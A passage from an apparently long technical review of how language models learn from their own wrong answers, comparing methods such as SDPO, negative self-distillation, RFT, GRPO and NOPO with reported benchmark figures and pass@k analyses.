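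That name suggests a problem with the marking rather than the reasoning. If so, about 70% of the "wrong" mathematics solutions may have been largely or entirely sound. The share for MMLU was 23%, and wrong solutions had a much smaller advantage there. Two datasets are too few to establish a connection between this share and the advantage, but they show that a wrong final answer may be weak evidence about the steps before it.

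The format of the answers may also have affected the results. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would get about 10% right. The score must therefore depend on whether the model gives its answer in the expected form, and training on correct mathematics solutions may have prepared it less well for that.

Imitating its own mistakes should not give a model the same benefit. If the model's success rate is r, its wrong answers have total probability 1 − r, so the average SFT update on them is ∇log(1 − r) = −∇r/(1 − r). This update points in the opposite direction to the policy gradient and lowers the success rate. The models in the experiment could improve because another model, trained for long reasoning, wrote the solutions they imitated. Di and colleagues found that SFT on wrong solutions after reinforcement learning did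 not consistently improve on reinforcement learning alone.

### Using feedback as context

*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is whether you won. Distillation on the student's own answers is more like having a coach who grades every move. The coach, or teacher, is normally a stronger model. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student.

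The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is a copy of the model that also has extra information in its prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution. It doesn't write a new answer. It processes the student's answer and computes, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

loss = Σ over positions, Σ over tokens, p × log(p/q)

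where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. This measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they match. Some versions use a related measure. As *VASPO* (2026) specifies, gradients flow only through p, so the teacher's probabilities act as fixed targets.

Suppose the student gives "+" a probability of 0.6 and "−" a probability of 0.4 at one point in a program. The teacher, which has an error message in its prompt, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss at this position is 0.38, and training shifts probability from "+" to "−". Where the message does not change the teacher's probabilities, the loss is zero, so training leaves the correct parts of a wrong answer largely unchanged.

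Hübotter and colleagues show that the gradient is also a policy gradient, in which each possible token has its own advantage, log(q/p). In the example, "+" has an advantage of −1.10 and "−" has +0.69, whereas GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage. Like NFT, the method can be classed as supervised learning by its loss or as reinforcement learning by its gradient.

Their version is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). If the model has solved a question in any of its current attempts, that solution goes into the teacher's prompt for the failed attempts. Otherwise the prompt contains the feedback from the failed attempt, such as the error message and the input that caused it. On LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. The training feedback came from half of each problem's tests, so the scores probably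 show how well the model learned these 131 problems, not how well it solves new ones. On science questions and tool use, where the test questions were new and there was no text feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

Plain SFT also did well. Hübotter and colleagues had the teacher write complete answers and fine-tuned the model on the successful ones. The model then scored 42.7%, slightly above GRPO. This took twice as many generated answers as SDPO and made the model lose more of its other skills.

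SDPO depends on how well the model uses information in its prompt. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest models tested. The teacher also can't change too quickly. When it was an exact copy of the current student, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A slowly updated copy reached 49.3%, and a copy frozen at the start of training reached 48.8%.

### How much SDPO depends on successful answers

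In another comparison, Hübotter and colleagues varied the information they gave the teacher. Feedback alone clearly helped, bringing the trained model's score to 39.9%. The score was 42.6% when the teacher instead got one of the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% when it got both.

*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much heavier dependence on correct attempts. In one task, the model had to write programs in an unfamiliar language that check coloured tapes for a pattern. It wrote one answer per question, so no other attempt could supply a correct solution, and SDPO raised the success rate only from 0.38% to 0.95%. More samples would have made little difference at first, since at a 0.38% success rate only 3% of groups of eight contain a correct answer.

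They then had the model explain each failure in writing and keep a running list of lessons. The teacher's prompt included both, along with any correct solution the model had already found. The success rate rose to 35.80%. Without the explanations, the share of individual test cases that the programs passed fell from 77.0% to 51.4%. The explanations seem to help because they identify which decision caused a failure, which raw error messages don't show. On a different programming task, however, accuracy declined late in training, and Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO once successes are common.

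Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn without any correct answer if it gets enough attempts. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine programming problems that it almost never solved, using only the feedback from its failures until it found a solution. SDPO succeeded within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for keeping past feedback in the prompt without training. After 321 attempts, SDPO also solved one problem that neither alternative solved.

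### When the teacher has too much information

A correct solution in the teacher's prompt can also do harm. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7B reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it solved less than half the time. Its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With a full solution in the prompt, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

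The model doesn't need to explore or check its work when the prompt contains the solution, but a student without the solution does. SDPO with full solutions lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Accuracy fell less when the solution included only the final write-up, without the exploratory reasoning.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary SFT. Training the model on 800 correct answers it wrote with a solution in its prompt lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy from 54.8% to 20.2%, while training on 800 correct answers it wrote without one lowered it only to 51.0%. Methods that use hints, as STaR does, could also lower accuracy in this way.

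Leaving out expressions of doubt may be harmful even without a hint. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), two models trained on 800 of their own correct answers, which they had written under an instruction not to express doubt. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one model's score then fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, a loss of two problems, and the other's fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, a loss of four.

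Some reported gains from self-distillation may also come from a change of reasoning mode. Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found no lasting improvement in mathematics when the teacher, the student and the test all used the same mode. A teacher with long reasoning switched on could improve a student with it switched off, but this mostly transfers a skill the model already has.

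### Negative Self-Distillation

Pei and colleagues turn the method around and move the student away from a bad teacher. For each question, the model writes an answer and then a prompt designed to induce flawed reasoning, such as an instruction to act as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the original model processes the student's answer twice, with and without this prompt. The loss for each token is

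loss = gate / (2 − p) + 0.01 × p_ref × log(p_ref / p)

where the gate is p_bad − p_ref, or zero if that is negative. Here p is the student's probability for the token, p_bad is the frozen copy's probability with the bad prompt, and p_ref is its probability without it.

The gate selects tokens that the bad prompt makes more probable, so a comma that is equally likely with and without the prompt gets no penalty. The fraction 1/(2 − p) is a bounded form of the unlikelihood loss and never exceeds 1. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the size of its gradient with respect to the logit is about 0.01 before multiplying by the gate, compared with 0.99 for the unlikelihood loss. The second term keeps the student close to the original model. Without it, training collapsed after about 120 steps.

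The method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics tests by 7.5 points, Qwen3-8B's by 6.0 and Qwen3-1.7B's by 2.3. Ordinary self-distillation with correct solutions gained at most 1.1 points. The trained 4B model also used more words that signal rechecking, with an average of 7.5 per answer, up from 3.6 before training. Ordinary self-distillation reduced this average to 2.2.

No verifier grades the answers, so the method doesn't use negative feedback in the strict sense. It's also unclear whether the model learns to avoid particular flaws, because the method still performed competitively when Pei and colleagues replaced the bad prompt with irrelevant Wikipedia articles. The main tests had long reasoning switched off, so part of the gain could come from restoring checking habits that the model uses when long reasoning is on. However, the method also outperformed the competing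 methods with long reasoning on.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods when they train on a model's own answers, except where it mentions a stronger model.

| Method | Pairs | Verifier | Text feedback | Fresh samples | Can it learn from a question with no correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | No | Yes, or a rule that finds bad tokens | No | No | Yes, but only what to avoid |
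| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | Only in the iterated form | No |
| Tagged training | No | Yes | Optional | No | Only indirectly, through the "incorrect" tag |
| Corrections (LEMMA) | A mistake and its correction | Yes | An explanation of the mistake | No | Only if a stronger model writes the correction |
| Imitation of wrong answers | No | Only to select them | No | No | Only if a stronger model writes the answers |
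| SDPO | No | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes, with text feedback |
| Negative Self-Distillation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, since it never checks the answers |

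## How much wrong answers and fresh samples each contribute

Two differences could explain GRPO's lead over RFT. GRPO trains on wrong answers as well as correct ones, and it keeps drawing new answers from the current model, while RFT often trains on answers that the model wrote before training began. If the fresh samples produce the lead, RFT can catch up by drawing new answers more often, with no change to its loss. If training on wrong answers produces it, the developer needs a different loss, such as the one in Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT).

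### A controlled comparison on a counting task

Lakshya Chaudhry tried to separate these explanations in *Is it RL or Data?*, using questions that a program can generate and check exactly. For each question, the model has to start with a range of whole numbers, change it in several steps and give a single number as the answer. In one, it has to take the numbers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then keep only those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and report the lower of the two middle values, which is 652.

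Before any training, Chaudhry recorded hypotheses, predictions and a criterion for success. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the typical variation between runs and had the same sign on a separate set of harder questions. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base. Each method had three runs, with different random seeds, on each of three question sets:

- 100 easy questions
- 100 questions of mixed difficulty
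- the 73 questions in the mixed set that the original model had answered correctly between one and seven times in eight attempts (the curated set)

The curated set tests whether GRPO does well only because it skips questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong. If so, RFT should catch up when it trains on the same questions.

Chaudhry tuned RFT over 27 runs but ran GRPO with a published recipe, without tuning it. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods used 192 answers per question, which RFT sampled entirely from the original model and GRPO sampled over 300 training steps. The table shows the percentage of 300 new questions that the trained models answered correctly. The original model scored 67.3%.

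| Training questions | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

All three leads met the criterion, although only the curated comparison was in the original plan. GRPO's answers were longer and exceeded the length limit more often, and each answer over the limit counted as a failure. Even if every overlong RFT answer were correct and every overlong GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On the harder questions, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers exceeded the limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusions from those scores.

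Better questions don't explain the lead. Chaudhry predicted that the curated set would recover most of the lead, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the mixed set.

RFT barely improved on the original model, and the reason may have little to do with wrong answers. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, so the 34 hard questions in the mixed set supplied only 595 of its 7,961 training examples. GRPO gained most on hard questions. With the mixed set, it raised accuracy on hard test questions from 29.0% to 58.0%, while no RFT set raised average accuracy on them above 29.7%. Chaudhry acknowledges that capping the number of correct answers kept per question might have narrowed the gap.

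Chaudhry tested fresh samples by running three rounds of RFT on the curated set, using answers from the latest model in each round. This scored 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The gain is uncertain because running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

The other 7.7 points can't all be attributed to wrong answers, because GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, compared with three times for RFT. GRPO also had five times the learning rate and 37% more answers. The comparison doesn't include a run in which RFT draws new samples at every step.

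### Removing wrong answers and fresh samples separately

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) included that kind of RFT. Its models judged code instead of writing it. Each question gave the model a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, and the model had to reason about them and pick the only one that was fully correct. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

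The table gives the average accuracy of four methods over four test sets. Each method had the same number of training updates, and random guessing would average 32.1%.

| Method | Wrong answers? | Fresh samples? | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | No | No | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| DPO | Yes | No | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| RFT | No | Yes | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

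Switching from GRPO to RFT, which removes the wrong answers, lowered scores by 12 to 13 points at every model size. Switching from GRPO to DPO, which removes the fresh samples, lowered them by 23 points at 1.5B, 9 at 7B and 7 at 14B. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that fresh samples matter most for small models and that wrong answers matter about equally at all sizes.

The second conclusion depends on the starting point. Adding wrong answers to SFT, which gives DPO, gained 2.4 points at 1.5B, but 16.0 at 7B and 15.3 at 14B. If we average the two ways of measuring their effect, wrong answers account for 28% of the gap between SFT and GRPO at 1.5B, 56% at 7B and 65% at 14B.

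Unfinished answers also distort the results for the smallest model. An answer with no readable verdict counted as wrong, which is how SFT and DPO could score below random guessing. At 1.5B, 43% of DPO's answers had a readable verdict, compared with 73% of RFT's and 99% of GRPO's. (GRPO's reward included a penalty for breaking the format.) Dividing each score by the share of readable answers gives a rough accuracy for the answers that did reach a verdict:

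| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 44% | 62% | 69% |
| GRPO | 45% | 70% | 84% |

The unreadable answers may have been to harder questions, so these figures are only approximate. They suggest that wrong answers helped the smallest model mainly by training it to finish in the right format, and that they had more effect on judgement in larger models.

The details of RFT mattered as much as the wrong answers did. The 14B model scored 51.2% when it trained on all its correct answers, and 67.2%, the score in the first table, when it trained on at most five per question. That 16-point difference is larger than the 13-point gap between RFT and GRPO. Chaudhry's RFT had no cap, so some of GRPO's lead on the counting task may come from the same problem.

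DPO is also an imperfect stand-in for GRPO without fresh samples, because it has a different loss and its stored wrong answers came from models of several sizes. Another test of freshness kept the GRPO loss but made four updates on each batch of answers instead of one, which lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. That version also clipped the likelihood ratios differently, so older samples may not explain the whole drop.

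Each configuration had only one run. With Olmo3-7B, a model from another family, GRPO scored 76.1% and RFT 70.7%. This 5.4-point gap is less than half the gap for the Qwen-based 7B model. For the 14B models, the differences nearly vanished on questions where the wrong candidates had passed at least 70% of their tests, with RFT scoring 65.2%, GRPO 66.8% and DPO 67.6%. At this size, DPO used about a fifth as much compute per training step as GRPO.

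### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) kept the samples fresh and changed only which answers the model trained on. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, teaching it to make those less probable. Both copies used the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and generated eight new answers to each problem in a batch.

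| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC 2023, pass@1 | AMC 2023, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
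| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The copy that trained only on its mistakes came within a point of GRPO on single attempts and beat it at pass@256 on all three tests. Its pass@256 leads on AIME and AMC are one problem each. On MATH, a much larger test, training only on correct answers lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, while training only on wrong answers did not lower it.

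The gap between training on wrong answers and training on correct ones was wider for Qwen3-4B. With long reasoning switched off, training on wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, while training on correct answers alone produced no improvement. GRPO raised it to 93.9%. The original model scored 94.5% with long reasoning switched on, so GRPO and training on wrong answers may mostly have recovered a skill it already had.

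In theory, it shouldn't matter whether the model trains on correct answers or penalises wrong ones, because with unlimited fresh samples the average update is the same. But the noise in individual updates differs. Suppose a question has two correct solutions, A and B, with a probability of 0.3 each, and one wrong answer with a probability of 0.4. If the model samples A, an SFT step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.7 and lowers B's by 0.3, which makes A 2.7 times as probable as B. If the model samples the wrong answer, penalising that answer raises the logits of A and B by 0.3 each, so they stay equally probable.

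Training on correct answers therefore randomly shifts the balance between A and B each time, and whichever gets ahead turns up more often in later samples. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that entropy dropped quickly when they trained on correct answers alone and stayed close to the original model's level when they trained on wrong answers alone. With GRPO and PPO, entropy was in between.

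### When wrong answers alone are not enough

Both of those models were already good at mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* repeated the comparison with a general Qwen model and a Llama model, and added SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that neither model could solve at first. The runs that trained on both right and wrong answers used DAPO, the refined version of GRPO.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct only | Wrong only | Both |
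|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 24.8 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

On the logic puzzles, wrong answers alone gave no gain, while correct answers alone gave more than half the full gain. This fits the paper's rule that wrong answers alone help only a model that is already strong in the subject, but Llama's mathematics scores don't fit it well. The paper classes Llama as weak in mathematics based on pass@k, yet wrong answers alone helped it slightly more than correct ones did.

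The noise calculation for RFT suggests why the starting level matters. By the same reasoning, training on wrong answers alone needs (1 − r)/r times as many samples as training on correct answers alone to learn equally reliably whether a step helps, where r is the success rate. The factor is one-third when r = 0.75 and rises to 15 when r = 1/16, because a single wrong answer carries little information when nearly every answer is wrong.

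Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models needed both kinds of answer, and that training on only one kind failed in different ways:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind alone, but less than with both.
- A 7B model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when it trained only on correct ones. When it trained only on wrong ones, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

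Penalties alone make wrong answers less likely without specifying what should become more likely, which would explain the garbled text. Correct answers in the same batch supply that target.

The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B conflicts with that of Zhu and colleagues, who found that training the same model on wrong answers alone worked nearly as well as GRPO. The age of the samples may explain the difference. Judging by the batch sizes, Tang and colleagues made 16 updates on each batch of answers, compared with four in the earlier experiment, and penalizing wrong answers is riskier when they are older. The training questions also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

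The two teams agree more closely on how to weight correct and wrong answers. Tang and colleagues got the best validation results when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. They also tested the version that gives correct answers one-tenth weight, which averaged 0.8 to 1.2 points above DAPO over five tests for all three models.

Weighting tokens individually helped more. Tang and colleagues gave extra weight early in training to improbable tokens in correct answers and to probable tokens in wrong ones. Both changes keep entropy up by making the improbable tokens more likely and the probable ones less likely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score rose to 40.4%, compared with 36.3% for DAPO.

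### Verifiers that are reliable only when they reject

Wrong answers are also useful when a developer can't trust the correct ones. A program that fails a test certainly has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this imbalance on answers from Qwen3-4B:

| Questions and verifier | Rejected answers that were really wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the verifier caught |
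|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, checks of format and basic rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench, the model checking its own work | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Both RFT and GRPO would make the wrongly accepted answers more probable. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) trains only on the rejected answers. For each of them, the loss is

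loss = (share of the group accepted) × (2/β) × log(1 + R^β)

where R is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model, and β is a setting. The loss can't fall below zero, and its push fades as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 1, the push is 1 at R = 1 and 0.18 at R = 0.1, before multiplying by the accepted share.

Weighting by the share of accepted answers guards against the undirected shifts in probability that can ruin training on wrong answers alone. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers to a question, the weight is 0.25, and if it accepts none, the weight is zero. NOPO never trains on the accepted answers, but it uses their number as a sign that the model has better answers to shift probability towards.

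Averaged over five sets of programming, logic and mathematics questions, NOPO raised the pass@16 of Qwen3-4B from 46.9% to 52.9% and that of Qwen3-8B from 44.9% to 52.1%. GRPO, with the same imperfect verifiers, reached 48.9% and 48.3%. The method that gives accepted answers one-tenth weight scored between NOPO and GRPO for both models. Varied answers improve pass@16, and training on wrong answers tends to preserve variety, so NOPO's advantage may be smaller on a test of single attempts.

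Xu and colleagues' reason for using wrong answers is based on the verifier's reliability, not on how much information those answers contain. The better method depends on whether the verifier is more reliable when it accepts answers or when it rejects them. When it often rejects correct answers, as in the programming experiments where false rejections hurt GRPO, RFT is safer because it trains only on accepted answers.

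### Doubts about results on Qwen models

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and Qwen's mathematics scores can rise even when the reward contains no information. *Mirage or Method?* tested several kinds of reward:

| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| Accurate | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| Random | 57.5 | 26.8 | 10.2 |
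| Incorrect | 57.0 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 31.5 | 1.5 |

In mathematics, training with a random reward gave Qwen 55% of the gain it got from an accurate reward, but made Llama worse. A method can therefore look effective on Qwen even if the model learned little from the verifier. Training on wrong answers alone achieved 92% of the full gain on MATH500, or 83% if we count only the improvement beyond the random reward.

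Qwen may have seen some of the test questions before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Other researchers have blamed such leaks for the gains from random rewards. But the paper reports a similar effect on a set of puzzles about mathematical operations, where neither model could complete a single question. A random reward raised Qwen's score on the puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. The paper concludes instead that these rewards bring out skills the model already has.

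Random rewards don't always help Qwen, however. On Chaudhry's counting task, a random reward lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%. Updates from a random reward average to zero, so any steady benefit must come from another part of the training procedure. Clipping is one candidate, but it had no effect in Chaudhry's experiment, which made only one update per batch. The tasks also differed, and the random reward was run only once, so it is still unclear why the results don't match.

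The same experiment also tested a reward for stating a clear final answer, right or wrong. This format reward slightly lowered accuracy when the model always chose its most probable token, but raised it from 42.5% to 60.3% at a temperature of 1. No version of RFT exceeded 58.5% at that temperature. On GSM8K, the format reward raised accuracy from 88.0% to 93.2%. GRPO reached between 92.7% and 93.3%, so checking whether answers were correct added nothing measurable on that test.

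### Why the estimates differ

The table shows how much of the gain from GRPO or DAPO each experiment achieved using only correct answers. Gains are measured from the original model's score.

| Experiment | New answers during training | Score before training | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mirage or Method?*, Qwen, mathematics | Every round | 40.8 | 98% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen, mathematics | Every round | 23.6 | 88% |
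| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen, MATH | Every round | 63.2 | 83% |
| Samineni and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | Every round | 0.1 | 75% |
| *Mirage or Method?*, Llama, logic | Every round | 0.8 | 60% |
| *Mirage or Method?*, Qwen, logic | Every round | 1.5 | 57% |
| *Mirage or Method?*, Llama, mathematics | Every round | 32.5 | 52% |
| *Is it RL or Data?*, curated questions | Three rounds | 67.3 | 27% |
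| *Is it RL or Data?*, curated questions | Once | 67.3 | None |

When a Qwen model was trained on mathematics questions with fresh samples, correct answers alone produced 83% to 98% of the gain. This is consistent with NFT, in which Chen and colleagues credit correct answers with 80%. The share was lower for logic puzzles and for Llama, and lowest by far in Chaudhry's experiment, which used the oldest samples. That experiment also used the fewest questions, 73 compared with about 860,000 for Xiong and colleagues, and training repeatedly on so few questions would favour memorising. Nobody has varied the number of questions and the age of the samples separately.

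Subtracting these shares from 100% doesn't give the contribution of wrong answers, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers overlap. On MATH, training on correct answers alone gave 83% of GRPO's gain, and training on wrong answers alone gave 95%. The 80% estimate for NFT comes from adding wrong answers last, and adding them first could have given a very different split.

Adding wrong answers to RFT with fresh samples raised scores by 0.7 points for Qwen on MATH500 and 2.2 on MATH, but by 17.8 on the logic puzzles, where wrong answers by themselves had produced no gain. Abdulsalam and colleagues likewise found GRPO's largest lead over RFT on their hardest problems. Wrong answers may help most later in training, once the model has produced enough correct answers to compare them with.

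## Whether self-training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Self-training usually raises pass@1. It can do this by making rare correct answers common, for example by raising the model's success rate on a question from 1% to 50%. It can also let the model solve questions that the starting model wouldn't have solved in any realistic number of attempts. Both are improvements, but only the second gives a user with a verifier something they couldn't already get by sampling the old model many times.

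The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one reliable depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so its success rate r is never exactly zero.

### What pass@k can separate

The usual test compares the original and trained models' pass@k on the same questions at a large k, often 64 to 1,024. Suppose a model solves each of two questions 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@64 has fallen from 96% to 50%, so the two models' pass@k curves cross. A trained model that stays ahead at large k either still solves the questions the original could solve or solves enough new ones to make up for those it lost.

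A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't answer a question. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, the model fails all of 256 attempts 77% of the time, yet at least one of 4,096 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. If the chance is 0.00001, all 256 attempts almost always fail too, but 4,096 attempts would produce a correct answer only 4% of the time. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, concludes from such cases that claims about a large k need at least k samples.

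Lucky guesses can make pass@k overstate a model's ability. On a question with five options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 97%. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it has a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions. Among GSM8K problems that the original model solved in less than 5% of attempts, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of the six clear cases. Programs that have to pass a set of tests are much harder to guess.

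The token limit also matters, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong and original models often write longer answers than their trained versions. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, with the original model it came from. An 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the original's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every k up to 64. At 32,000 tokens, the original overtook it.

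### Two rounds of self-training with an exact checker

Strozzi (2026) applied the test to supervised self-training in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. The model sees two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as a name, date or email address, and has to write a program in a small language that makes the same change. The program is correct only if it also works on examples the model hasn't seen. An interpreter checks this exactly, and no stronger model is involved.

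The model was Qwen3-4B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter so that everything could run on one graphics card. Strozzi had already trained it on programs with up to three parts, and used this version rather than the released Qwen model as the starting point for the comparisons. In each of two rounds, the model wrote programs for new tasks, and Strozzi used the interpreter to select those that worked on the unseen examples. He then fine-tuned the next version on only the programs selected in that round. Strozzi ran the whole process four times.

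On 200 easier test tasks, pass@8 rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On 200 harder tasks, with programs of up to four parts, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. Strozzi attributes the slowdown to shrinking room for improvement, but that is probably only part of the reason. If pass@8 could rise only as high as the starting model's pass@64, the first round took up about a third of the available room on the easier tasks, yet the second gain was about three-quarters smaller than the first.

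The table gives one run's results as percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Easier, pass@8 | Easier, pass@64 | Harder, pass@8 | Harder, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model solved more tasks than the starting model at 8 samples. At 64 samples, the starting model solved more in all four runs on both sets, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200. Self-training had made some rare programs common but had made others too rare to find.

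Meanwhile, the model added a wider variety of programs to its own training data, with the average number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. The two results are compatible because a model can find more ways to solve the tasks it already solves while solving fewer tasks overall.

Four runs that agree are better evidence than one, but all four appear to be compared with the same measurement of the starting model. If that score was high by luck, it would have favoured the starting model in every comparison. Strozzi also acknowledges that the experiment covers only one small model, one artificial language and two rounds. An average score also can't rule out that the trained model solved a few tasks the starting model never would have.

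There is little other evidence on supervised training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training only on fresh correct answers lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points, which is consistent with the evidence above. Apple's simple self-distillation raised pass@5 more than pass@1 on its Qwen models, but five samples are too few to show which problems a model can solve.

### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

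Yue and colleagues had found the same crossover with reinforcement learning. They compared original and trained models from the Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals usually overtook them within tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32B model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. Nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that a trained model could solve were ones its original could also solve. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

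Judging by the probabilities the original model assigned to them, the trained model's answers were also among the kinds the original was most likely to write. This suggests that the training only selected from answers the original model could already produce, but the check covered just two problems.

The main counterexample is ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5B model with reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. As Strozzi describes it, ProRL raised pass@k across the whole range of k and solved some problems that the original model had failed at every number of samples tried, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report, describes prolonged training of the same starting model on 136,000 problems in five areas, using about 16,000 hours of processor time. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on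 logic puzzles, but gains in pass@1 could come from new abilities or from existing ones becoming more reliable.

Strozzi suspects that some of ProRL's zero scores came from too few samples. In Strozzi's own task, the model scored zero on several categories of program when each had only three to five test tasks, but it solved 5% to 38% of such tasks in a larger sample.

Yang retested the ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 answers to each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows each model's change from its original version, in percentage points.

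| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Is the crossing statistically supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

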